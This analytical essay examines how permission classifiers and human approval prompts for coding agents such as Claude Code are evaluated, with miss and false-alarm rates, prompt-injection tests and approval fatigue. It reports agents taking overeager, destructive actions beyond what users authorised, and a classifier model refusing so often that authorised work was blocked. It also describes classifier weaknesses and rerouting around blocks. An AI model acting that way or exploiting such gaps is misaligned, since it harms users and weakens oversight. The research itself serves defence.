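Sandboxes make tests repeatable and keep mistakes harmless. Li, Choe and colleagues ran more than 7,000 trials and could restore every mock account to its starting state before each task. Wang and colleagues could restart the agent from the same summary with and without a reminder of the rule, and found that a reminder helps but doesn't solve the problem. A live inbox changes after every attempt, and few people would let an agent that deletes emails 30% of the time run on theirs.

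*"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* compares controlled tests of agents to wind tunnels, which give engineers useful measurements of a wing but no guarantee about untested conditions. *AI Sandboxes* proposes the rule that a claim about deployment can be no stronger than the weakest evidence it needs. Yue's test inbox provided weeks of evidence that the agent could follow the instruction, but apparently none that the instruction would survive compaction. By this rule, those weeks gave almost no support to the claim that the real inbox was safe.

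A sandbox is the right choice for comparing two versions of a safeguard, finding out why one fails, or testing actions that are too dangerous to allow on real accounts. It is much less useful for discovering which features of ordinary use matter. Wang and colleagues knew to make their inbox larger than the compaction limit because Yue had already reported the problem.

Developers can add two steps between testing an agent on a small test inbox and giving it full permissions on a real one. They can first run the agent on a full-sized copy of the real inbox, then give it read-only access to the original and check whether it tries to delete anything. Both steps would expose the agent to a realistic volume of email without putting any of it at risk.

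## One permission classifier tested on different sets of actions

A test in a realistic setting can still mislead if it includes the wrong actions. In 2026, Anthropic and outside researchers tested the permission classifier in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on several sets of dangerous actions. The classifier missed 5.7% of one set and 81% of another. The product changed between some of the tests, but most of the gap probably comes from eligibility, meaning which actions each test included.

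### Which actions the classifier judges

The classifier is part of auto mode, a setting in which Claude Code works without asking the user to approve each step. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three routes an action can take.

Claude Code immediately allows tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, and commands the user has chosen to always allow. But it suspends very broad permissions, such as one covering every shell command, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier. It also allows edits to files inside the project folder, since developers can review those later through version control. Everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

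The classifier works in two stages. In the first, a model answers yes or no without reasoning and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, the model evaluates the action again, reasoning step by step before deciding. The second stage is meant to remove false alarms, so an action runs if either stage clears it.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' output. Anthropic withholds the explanations so that the agent can't use them to persuade the classifier to approve an action. It withholds the output because a file or web page may contain a prompt injection. As a result, the classifier often can't check what a command refers to. If the agent cancels a job by its number, the classifier may be unable to determine whose job it is.

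When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets a reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops and asks the user how to proceed.

Anthropic's current documentation lists some exceptions to this scheme. Edits to certain sensitive files go to the classifier even if the files are inside the project, and the classifier also receives the project's standing instructions. Anthropic also warns there that compaction can remove a limit the user states in conversation, such as "don't push", as apparently happened to Yue's instruction.

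### Anthropic's first results

By early April 2026, Anthropic had published results for three sets of actions:

| Set of actions | Number | Result |
|---|---:|---|
| Real tool calls from Anthropic employees | 10,000 | 0.4% false alarms |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | 17% missed |
| Synthetic data leaks | 1,000 | 5.7% missed |

On its own, the first stage missed 6.6% of the overeager actions but blocked 8.5% of the real calls. Adding the second stage removed about 95% of those false alarms but more than doubled the miss rate for overeager actions.

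The classifier missed nine of the 52 real overeager actions (17%), which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. For the synthetic leaks, the interval is about 4% to 7%. The two intervals don't overlap, so the classifier almost certainly missed a larger share of the real overeager actions than of the synthetic leaks. If Anthropic had published only the synthetic result, the classifier's miss rate would have looked about a third as high.

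These intervals account only for sampling error. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out any that nobody noticed. Anthropic also seems to have used these actions to make design decisions, including how cautious to make the first stage, and a system usually scores better on the cases that guided its design than on new ones. Both problems suggest that the true rate for Anthropic's staff is more likely above 17% than below it. Even so, these 52 actions are the closest in the table to accidents in ordinary use.

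In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the classifier would treat this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

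Whether 17% is good depends on what auto mode replaces. Anthropic says auto mode is a substantial improvement for people who now use bypass mode, but arguably a step backwards for people who carefully approve every action.

### A benchmark of unclear requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on requests that make it hard to tell what the user has consented to. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests for routine maintenance, such as deleting old branches (separate lines of work on the code) or restarting services. The user's goal is always clear, but many requests leave it uncertain which objects the agent may touch, how many, or how risky the operation is. Claude Code responded with 253 actions that would have changed something. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the dangerous ones (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

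That figure combines two kinds of failure. The paper's percentages work out to these counts:

| | Dangerous | Harmless |
|---|---:|---:|
| Judged and blocked | 27 | 22 |
| Judged and allowed | 64 | 47 |
| Never sent to the classifier | 51 | 42 |
| Total | 142 | 111 |

The classifier misjudged 64 of the 115 actions it missed. The other 51 were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode allowed without review, so even a perfect classifier would have missed them.

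The gap was widest in tasks that involved cleaning up old build files, where 92.9% of dangerous actions got through. The expected command-line tool was often unavailable, so the agents edited the files that recorded the system's state instead. In ordinary use the tool would usually be installed, so fewer actions might skip review. But the weakness also exists outside the benchmark, because many real projects contain files that control live services. The current documentation describes a partial safeguard, in which the classifier checks whether a change the agent commits or pushes would leak secrets or make a deployment more exposed.

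The classifier also did badly on the 160 actions it judged. It blocked 27 of the 91 dangerous ones (30%) and 22 of the 69 harmless ones (32%). Because these rates were so close, a block was almost no help in identifying which of these actions were dangerous.

Ji and colleagues describe Anthropic's 17% as a result from production traffic, although it comes from the 52 selected actions. But they are right that the two studies tested different workloads and don't contradict each other.

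### Stating what the agent may do

In November 2026, Yang, Zhou and colleagues ran the same 128 requests through newer versions of three coding agents, each with its own permission classifier (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*). Claude Code's classifier missed 13 of 24 actions (54%) that went beyond what the user was supposed to have authorised, and blocked 19 of 52 authorised actions (37%).

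The study counted only actions that reached the classifier, so its 54% should be compared with the earlier study's 70% rather than 81%. With only 24 actions, that difference could be due to chance. When the researchers resubmitted the same 24 actions without changing anything, the classifier missed 10 in one run and 16 in another.

More importantly, the classifiers missed so much because 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions across the three products broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. Under the benchmark's answer key, the agent may delete only that user's own files, but this limit isn't in the request. A human reviewer who had only the request couldn't have known the rule either, though a careful one might have asked.

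Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating which environment, owner and part of the software the agent could touch. They resubmitted the recorded actions with these fuller requests:

| Product | Missed before | Missed after | False alarms before | False alarms after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

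Making a classifier stricter normally reduces misses but increases false alarms. Here both fell, so the extra sentence helped the classifiers tell the two kinds of action apart. Switching to a stronger model did not have this effect. Claude Opus 5.5, used as Claude Code's classifier, missed only one of the 24 actions, but this was because it refused to answer at the second stage and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, false alarms rose from 23 to 134.

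Anthropic instructs the classifier to treat anything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so the 132 actions are misses by Anthropic's own standard. Applying that rule strictly would also block many harmless actions in these tasks, because the agent had to choose their targets too. The sensible response is often to ask the user, but a test that scores only "allow" and "block" gives no credit for asking.

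The wording of a request also affects which actions the agent proposes. With the original requests, 13 of Claude Code's 128 tasks ended with out-of-scope changes. When Yang and colleagues reran the tasks with the rules stated, Claude Code proposed no out-of-scope actions, so there were none for the classifier to miss.

Other studies have found the same effect in agents running without permission checks. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave Claude Code pairs of tasks that differed only in whether the request stated what the agent was authorised to do. Claude Code took overeager actions in none of the runs with the statement and in 17.1% of those without it. (This figure is unrelated to the classifier's 17% miss rate.) *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five combinations of agent and model on a range of clear and vague requests. Between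 55.8% and 67.8% of the runs in which the agent acted involved the wrong target or a broader action than necessary.

Both the agent and its classifier will therefore look safe if a researcher spells out the rules in every request, and dangerous if the researcher leaves them out. Knowing how often users state the rules themselves would help predict what happens in ordinary use, but none of these studies sampled real users' requests. Yang and colleagues also took their added sentences from the answer key, so the improvement is what users could expect if they wrote complete and correct rules every time.

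### Tests with deliberate attacks

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports two sets of adversarial tests. In the first, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to strengthen the classifier, and Apollo then retested it, including on attacks Anthropic had never seen. Across all the attacks, the share that the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%.

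The 7% includes attacks that Anthropic had studied. On the unseen set, the classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. If it had originally missed 12% of this set too, its new miss rate would be about 8%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have carried over to new attacks, at least those by the same testers. Anthropic cautions that the 7% isn't an estimate for real traffic.

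For the second set, the company Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. According to Anthropic, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three recent Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in bypass mode, which has no classifier. This would fit two successes in 2,160 attempts, if each of the three models faced all 720. The classifier had almost no successful attacks to stop, so the test mainly measured how well the models themselves resist these attacks.

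The designers had also optimised the attacks against an older model, so they might have found more effective ones by working on the new models directly. Ten runs of one scenario provide less information than ten different scenarios. If each of the 72 scenarios counts as one observation, zero successes is still compatible with a success rate of up to about 4%.

In a blog post about the announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) welcomed the result but asked for more independent confirmation. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* describes a different attack, by Johann Rehberger, that succeeded in 60% to 80% of attempts. Rehberger ran each of three variants only five times, so these rates are very rough, but they show that the zero in 720 doesn't extend to every attack. In Rehberger's paraphrase, Anthropic replied that the classifier was "best-effort".

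### Why one classifier has so many miss rates

The accuracy of a diagnostic test depends on who takes it. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains that many diseases have no sharp boundary and that tests make most of their errors on people close to the cut-off. A test therefore looks more accurate in a study that compares very ill patients with healthy people. In the paper's hypothetical example, a test for bacterial infection detects 97% of cases in such a study but only 72% in the general population.

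For the classifier, the cut-off is the limit of what the user has authorised. Sending a password file to an unknown website is far beyond that limit in almost any session. Deleting a particular branch after a request to "clean up old branches" is close to it, and the right answer may depend on who created the branch. The synthetic leaks probably include many actions far beyond the limit, although some used disguised commands. AmPermBench concentrates on actions close to it. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 89% of the commands in its experiment with paid testers, but the company considered every command in that experiment clearly dangerous.

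Another difference is whether the command itself shows the danger. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard command for clearing out old build files that is harmless in one project but deletes the source code in another. The command's effect depends on a file it reads, so a classifier that receives only the command can't tell the two cases apart. Wu and colleagues built 102 dangerous tasks in which an apparently harmless command runs a destructive tool, and paired each with a twin in which the same command runs a harmless tool. Approval systems that relied on text tended to block both twins or neither.

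Wu and colleagues included auto mode in their comparison but replaced its classifier model with one from OpenAI. Their results for auto mode are therefore weak evidence of how often the real product would miss hidden dangers. Anthropic's published rates don't help much either, because the company doesn't report hidden dangers separately.

Here is how the sets might score on eligibility for a developer who wants to know how well auto mode would prevent accidents in everyday work:

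| Set of actions | Missed | Eligibility | Reason |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Anthropic's 52 overeager actions | 17% | 4 | They come from real work, but only by Anthropic's staff, and only if someone noticed them. |
| AmPermBench, original requests | 81% | 2 | The tasks are plausible, but the researchers deliberately made many of the requests unclear. |
| AmPermBench, rules stated | 8% | 2 | The tasks are the same, but every request includes the complete rules. |
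| Anthropic's synthetic leaks | 5.7% | 1 | They cover one kind of danger, and none of them arose in real work. |
| Apollo's attacks, after hardening | 7% | 1 | Apollo designed them to get past the classifier. |

The two AmPermBench rows have the same score but very different results.

### How the mix of actions changes the overall rate

If a classifier's miss rate for each kind of dangerous action stays the same, its overall miss rate is the average of those rates, weighted by each kind's share of all dangerous actions.

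Suppose that a company's dangerous actions are of three kinds: data leaks like Anthropic's synthetic ones, overeager actions like its 52 real ones, and actions that follow unclear requests like those in AmPermBench. The classifier misses 5.7%, 17% and 81% of them respectively. Here are three invented mixes:

| Mix | Leaks | Overeager actions | Unclear requests | Overall miss rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
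| Mostly leaks | 80% | 15% | 5% | 11% |
| Mostly overeager actions | 20% | 70% | 10% | 21% |
| Many unclear requests | 10% | 40% | 50% | 48% |

For the first mix, the overall rate is 0.80 × 5.7% + 0.15 × 17% + 0.05 × 81%, or about 11%. The classifier is the same in all three rows. Even a small share of hard cases can noticeably raise the overall rate. If a fifth of the dangerous actions came from unclear requests and the rest resembled Anthropic's 52, the rate would be about 30% instead of 17%.

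The false-alarm rate also depends on the set of actions. In AmPermBench, auto mode blocked 22 of 111 harmless actions, or 20%. If one in 100 of a company's harmless actions were like those and the rest were like the calls from Anthropic's employees, the false-alarm rate would rise from 0.4% to about 0.6%, which means about 50% more interruptions.

A company can use this method to adapt published results to its own staff, but it needs to know how common each kind of dangerous action is in its own logs. It could estimate this from a random sample. Because dangerous actions are rare, the sample would have to be large, or the company could search for suspicious sessions and correct for the biased sampling. The published rate for each kind also has to apply to the company, and an 81% rate that partly reflects missing tools in a test environment may not. Averaging also gives every miss the same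 weight, although a leaked password can do far more harm than a deleted branch.

### Accidents and attacks need different samples

Security engineers have good reason to distrust representative samples, because attackers don't choose their methods at random. Suppose there are ten types of attack, and the classifier always stops nine of them but misses the tenth 70% of the time. If a test includes all ten equally, the miss rate is 7%, the same as in Apollo's second round. But an attacker who discovers the tenth type will succeed 70% of the time.

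This argument is sound for attacks but not for accidents, because an agent that misunderstands a request isn't searching for the classifier's weakest point. Its mistakes depend on the work people give it and how they describe that work, so a representative sample is the right basis for predicting how many will get past the classifier. A worst-case test would be misleading. The 81% from AmPermBench, for example, would be a poor forecast for a team that gives its agents precise instructions. Willison also treats damaging mistakes and prompt injection as separate problems, and worries more about the second.

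A test therefore needs two eligibility rules and should report two results. For accidents, researchers could take consecutive actions from ordinary users' sessions, including those with vague requests or outdated versions of the agent. They might include extra dangerous actions to measure the miss rate more precisely, as long as they restore the natural proportions when calculating the overall figure.

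For attacks, researchers would first specify what an attacker can do, such as which files or web pages the attacker can plant instructions in, whether the attacker knows the classifier's rules, and how many attempts the attacker gets. Any attack within those limits would be eligible. The researchers should then report the success rate of the best attack they found and how much effort it took to find. The number of attempts matters because an attack with a 7% chance of success has about a 20% chance of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts.

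Some accidents look a little like attacks, because when the classifier blocks an overeager agent, the agent learns the reason and can try another route. It may then find a gap without intending to evade the rules. These cases belong in the sample of accidents because they arise in ordinary work. Tests of a model that deliberately pursued its own goals would need to follow the rules for attacks, since the model could choose actions that exploit the classifier's weaknesses. Anthropic lists this as a possible cause of dangerous actions, but when it published the first results, it said it wasn't seeing such behaviour in practice. A sample of real sessions from that time would therefore have contained no examples to test.

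## Approval prompts: an experiment with 1,053 testers and the record of real use

A permission classifier takes over a decision that users used to make, so a developer considering one also needs to know how many dangerous actions users catch. In an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, paid testers working on someone else's code rejected only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. Users with their own files at stake may do better, but many users also avoid approval prompts entirely, which the experiment did not account for.

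### One swapped prompt per tester

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so the command did not run even if the tester approved it.

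Anthropic also gave the same commands to the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode. The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 (13.6%) and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers rejected only six that the classifier allowed. The remaining cells follow from those figures:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
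| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Chance can't explain a gap this large. The 95% confidence interval for the testers runs from about 12% to 16%.

The table also suggests that a person would add little as a second check behind the classifier. Testers caught 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked, probably because some commands were harder for both to recognise. Together they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. A person might read more carefully if shown only the few actions that the classifier marked as uncertain, but the experiment didn't test that.

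Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. The classifier's catch rate stayed flat. The obvious explanation is approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention after approving many prompts, but the drop could also reflect differences between testers, because each faced only one swapped prompt. Testers who barely read the prompts would have answered them faster, so they might have been overrepresented among those who had already answered 50. Choosing the position of the swap at random would rule this out, but Anthropic doesn't report how it chose the position.

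The 13.6% average depends on when the dangerous commands appeared. If most of them had come late in long sessions, the average would have been closer to 5%.

Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers rejected harmless prompts. Someone who rejected 13.6% of all prompts at random would get the same score without recognising any danger. Users reject about 3% of prompts in ordinary use. If the testers rejected harmless prompts at that rate, they could tell dangerous commands from harmless ones somewhat, but not well.

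### Scoring the experiment

Here are possible scores for a developer who wants to know whether to replace approval prompts with a classifier for ordinary users:

| Domain | Score | Reason |
|---|---:|---|
| Eligibility: users | 3 | The testers were professionals, but Anthropic doesn't report whether they used coding agents in their own work |
| Eligibility: actions | 1 | Every swapped command was clearly dangerous |
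| Recruitment: users | 1 | A vendor hired and paid them |
| Recruitment: actions | 1 | The commands came from the study's designers, not from the agent's work |
| Setting | 2 | Testers did coding work, but in an environment built for the study |
| Organisation | 4 | Answering the prompts took no staff or equipment that users lack |
| Flexibility of delivery | 1 | Every tester saw the dangerous prompt, and no personal settings could suppress it |
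| Flexibility of adherence: users | 3 | Testers could approve without reading, but they couldn't avoid the prompt |
| Flexibility of adherence: agents | blank | The agent hadn't proposed the command, so it had no refusal to work around |
| Follow-up | 2 | Each tester took part in one session and knew about the evaluation |
| Primary outcome | 2 | Rejecting a command stands in for avoiding harm |
| Primary analysis | 4 | The result counts all 1,053 testers, though Anthropic doesn't mention whether anyone dropped out |
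| Comparator (proposed) | 2 | The classifier competed with prompts alone, not with the usual mixture of prompts, exceptions and bypass mode |

Most of these scores are low, but the experiment wasn't a standard explanatory trial because it didn't test the prompts under ideal conditions. Prompts should work best when people care about the outcome and have time to read. These testers had a task to finish and no code of their own to protect. Their 13.6% is therefore evidence that prompts worked badly under these conditions, not that they can't work.

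### Would users do better with their own files?

The testers may well have been less careful than users would be, because approving a destructive command in a disposable environment has no consequences for the tester. A tester who realised this could reasonably have approved it without checking. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed others about how they handle permission requests. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 82.2% said they were more likely to grant a request in a controlled or isolated environment, 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 56.1% said they would never grant administrator access.

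However, the experiment made the testers' job easier in some ways. They knew someone was evaluating them, and the danger was visible in the command itself. The command was also unrelated to the agent's task, which should have made it stand out. In ordinary use, an overeager action usually fits the task and may look routine. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a Python set-up script, which could contain any code.

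People's reports of their own care are also unreliable, as Sunshine and colleagues' survey on browser warnings showed. Even by their own account, many developers are careless. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 47.7% of practitioners said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

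Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 64% often approve at least one type of action, such as running destructive commands or reading secret files, without close review. Among developers who carefully review the agent's code, the figure was 61%. Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to help either. Of those who had heard of at least one security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. This difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more actions. The percentages are rough because the sample was not representative and people may differ in what they consider "close review".

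Experts do not always judge independently either. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a trial in which 50 professional analysts did a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. The agent was randomly assigned an option to favour, and the analysts chose that option 86% of the time. This is weaker evidence about whether people approve dangerous commands, because an analyst can sensibly take advice when several options are reasonable.

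The 2007 bank study gives a rough idea of how much real stakes might matter. People using their own accounts were about 1.4 times as likely to heed the full-page warning as role-players who got no security instruction. If having their own files at stake improved the testers' catch rate by the same factor, it would rise from 13.6% to about 19%. The ratio comes from a small study of a different warning, but users would need to catch these commands at more than six times the testers' rate to match the classifier. The classifier would probably catch more of the obviously dangerous commands than typical users do, but nobody has measured how many more.

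That conclusion doesn't hold for every kind of action. The classifier did far worse on AmPermBench's unclear requests, where the user often has information that the classifier lacks, such as which branches a colleague still needs. Willison (2026) accepts that asking people to confirm every few steps doesn't produce safe behaviour, but points out that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands.

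### What a 97% approval rate can show

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, and suggests that many users do so by reflex. That may be true, but the approval rate can't establish it, because most prompts are for harmless actions that a careful person would approve too.

Suppose 10 of every 10,000 prompts are dangerous. One user reads every prompt and rejects all 10 dangerous actions, along with 290 harmless ones that they would rather handle differently. Another user reads none and rejects 300 prompts at random, which on average stops less than one of the 10 dangerous actions. Both users have an approval rate of 97%.

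OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has an Auto-review mode in which a separate agent, which does not tire, judges actions that would go outside the sandbox. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that it approves about 99% of these actions in OpenAI's internal use. In tests on synthetic overeager actions, the same reviewer denied 90.3%. Its high approval rate reflects the actions it is given to review, and the same could be true of some human reviewers.

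A change in the approval rate is just as ambiguous. Anthropic reported a rate of 93% in March 2026, so the rejection rate had more than halved by August. Users may have become less careful, or the agent may have proposed fewer bad actions.

Anthropic also compares single actions with plans. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent presents everything it intends to do, and the user can edit the plan before any work starts. Users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single actions, so they clearly don't approve everything by reflex. However, a plan gives them more to disagree with, and someone might reject a safe plan because it uses the wrong software library. The difference therefore doesn't show that people notice more dangers in plans, or that they would reject more single actions if they paid the same attention to them. It is still a good reason to test plan approval as a safeguard.

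Even detailed records of review leave this question open. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to public projects on GitHub. Reviewers approved 30.1% of these submissions in the first half of their active period and 36.8% in the second half. Their comments fell from 1.01 per review in the earliest reviews to 0.79 in the latest. Approval of human-written code in those projects fell over the same months, so reviewers weren't just becoming more lenient about all code.

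Yu and colleagues think habituation best explains this pattern, since reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents should have kept inspecting their code as closely. But the agents received updates during the study, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of whether the code improved. If it did, careful reviewers would also have approved more of it and written fewer comments, because they would have found fewer faults.

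To tell careful users from careless ones, researchers need some prompts to which they know the right answer. Anthropic's swapped prompt is one example. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) similarly proposes planting known errors in an agent's output during everyday oversight to see whether the user still catches them. A company could plant harmless decoys in its own employees' sessions, which would keep the clear right answer while improving the scores for recruitment and setting. Decoys would have to be rare, or people would start looking for them.

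### How users avoid the prompts

The experiment measured what people do when a prompt appears, but in ordinary use many people keep prompts from appearing. One way is to write an allow-rule, which lets the agent run certain commands without asking. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had created an allow-rule for shell commands by June 2026, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

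Some of these rules are very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allow any shell command, and that another 43% allow any command that starts an interpreter such as Python. An interpreter runs whatever code the agent gives it, including code that deletes files, so the second kind of rule is almost as permissive as the first. It is unclear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those with a rule. If they are percentages of all active users, nearly everyone with a rule has effectively turned off the prompts for shell commands. If they are percentages of users with a rule, about 24% of active users have done so.

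Another way is bypass mode, and 25% of interactive sessions start in it. Overall, 62% of users have used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. These figures are from before auto mode became the default. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* now lists auto mode as the built-in starting mode for terminal sessions, so the current mix is probably different.

OpenAI has found the same habits among its own staff. Trębacz and colleagues report that a "sizable minority" of users in internal traffic allowed every command beginning with the word "python". One person had set Codex to always allow a command that starts a second copy of Codex with its checks turned off. Other users switch to Full Access mode, in which the sandbox blocks nothing. Trębacz and colleagues blame the constant approval requests, which in OpenAI's example would interrupt the user for 720 of every 10,000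 actions.

Users who turn off approval prompts may still supervise the agent. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic analysis of Claude Code use. New users let the agent work without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with roughly 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and intervening. Watching can catch an agent that is gradually going wrong, but it does little to prevent the damage from a single command that deletes a folder in a fraction of a second.

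Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing access to files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026 and mostly from GitHub. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, and the rest described demonstrated attacks or weaknesses not yet exploited. They judged that missing or inadequate user review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80 of them, the user had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, a prompt appeared but didn't give the user enough information to judge the action, so six reports must have involved both problems.

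These reports show that both problems occur, but not how much bypass mode adds to the risk. Automatic approval played a part in 28% of the reports, close to the 25% of Claude Code sessions that start in bypass mode. If bypass sessions were much more dangerous than others, automatic approval might appear in a larger share of the reports. But the two figures cover different products and periods, and people who post about an accident may not mention their settings. Public reports also leave out the times when a prompt worked.

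The cases with uninformative prompts need a different remedy from the cases with no prompts. Showing fewer prompts may persuade people to leave them on, but it won't help anyone see what a script will do. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds the agent's changes until the user has reviewed them, and shows which files changed instead of which commands ran. In 112 routine tasks, agents using it succeeded as often as before and needed fewer interactions with the user. It is still unknown whether people would review the list of changes more carefully than they now read prompts.

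### The catch rate across all sessions

Anthropic's figures allow a rough intention-to-treat analysis, which also counts the sessions without prompts. If people catch 13.6% of dangerous actions when a prompt appears, and a quarter of sessions never show one, then prompts catch

0.75 × 13.6% + 0.25 × 0% = 10.2%

of dangerous actions overall. The 13.6% comes from paid testers, though, and the 25% from real users, so the result isn't a measurement of either group. It also depends on several assumptions:

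- Dangerous actions are equally common in both kinds of session. Bypass sessions may contain more of them, because people use bypass mode for long tasks.
- Sessions that start in bypass mode stay there, and bypass mode never asks. In fact, Claude Code still asks before a few actions, such as recognised commands to delete critical folders.
- In the other sessions, every dangerous action triggers a prompt. Allow-rules and switches to bypass mode partway through would break this assumption, which is why 10.2% is a maximum if the other assumptions hold.
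- People who keep the prompts on are as careful as the testers. They may well be more careful, both because their own files are at stake and because careless people are more likely to have turned the prompts off.

Changing one assumption at a time shows which ones matter:

| Assumption | Caught overall |
|---|---:|
| As above | 10.2% |
| Half of all dangerous actions occur in bypass sessions | 6.8% |
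| Allow-rules suppress 40% of the prompts for dangerous actions in the other sessions | 6.1% |
| Every dangerous action comes after 50 other prompts, when people catch 5% | 3.8% |
| People who keep the prompts on catch 30% | 22.5% |

The last row shows that prompts would catch less than a quarter of dangerous actions even if users caught them at twice the testers' rate. If a quarter of sessions ran in bypass mode, users in the other sessions would have to catch two-thirds of the dangerous actions they saw for prompts to catch half overall.

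The classifier's 89% needs the same adjustment. It would fall to about 67% if a quarter of sessions stayed in bypass mode after auto mode became the default. The classifier's advantage could be larger if auto mode attracts people who now use bypass mode. Anthropic reports that the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode to end the prompt fatigue that was pushing its engineers towards bypass mode, but does not say how many switched. An intention-to-treat analysis of a randomised trial in ordinary use would measure this effect, which the 1,053-tester experiment could not.

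Catching fewer actions also doesn't necessarily lead to more harm. Anthropic recommends bypass mode only for isolated containers and virtual machines, where a destructive command can't reach the user's files. Some of the sessions in that 25% presumably run in such environments.

### When more prompts make an agent less safe

Adding more prompts to make up for how little they catch can backfire if approval fatigue is real. Each prompt about a harmless action would leave users with less attention for a later prompt about a dangerous one.

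Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores this with a simulation. A guardrail scores the risk of each of 125 proposed actions, and sends those above a threshold to a person. The simulated person catches every dangerous action until they have seen a certain number of prompts, C, and then gets steadily worse. After n prompts, the chance of catching a dangerous action is

max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C)).

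With a capacity of 25, for example, the reviewer is perfect for the first 25 prompts, loses two percentage points with each further prompt, and stays at 20% after prompt 65.

Asking about too few actions lets danger through because nobody sees it, and asking about too many lets danger through because the reviewer is tired. The best policy lies between the two:

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to ask about | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through when asking about everything |
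|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan states that this is a model, not a study of people. The result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, and the percentages depend on an unusual set of 125 actions, 83 of which Turan labelled as either needing approval or too dangerous to run. In ordinary use, nearly all actions are harmless, so a good guardrail should be able to prompt for approval on far fewer than 64% of them.

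Even when exhausted, the model's simulated reviewer catches 20% of dangerous actions, whereas Anthropic's testers caught about 17% when fresh. Real people may therefore let much more through than the table suggests, though fatigue may also lower their catch rate by less.

Anthropic's two figures allow an estimate of when asking less often would be safer. Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions in a session, and people catch 17% of the dangerous ones in the first 50 prompts and 5% after that. If dangerous actions are equally likely at any point, asking about all 100 catches 11% of them. If a guardrail asks about only 40 actions, people catch 17% of the dangerous ones among those 40, so the guardrail catches more overall if the 40 include at least 65% of all the dangerous actions. This assumes that the earlier prompts caused the fall to 5%, which the experiment didn't establish.

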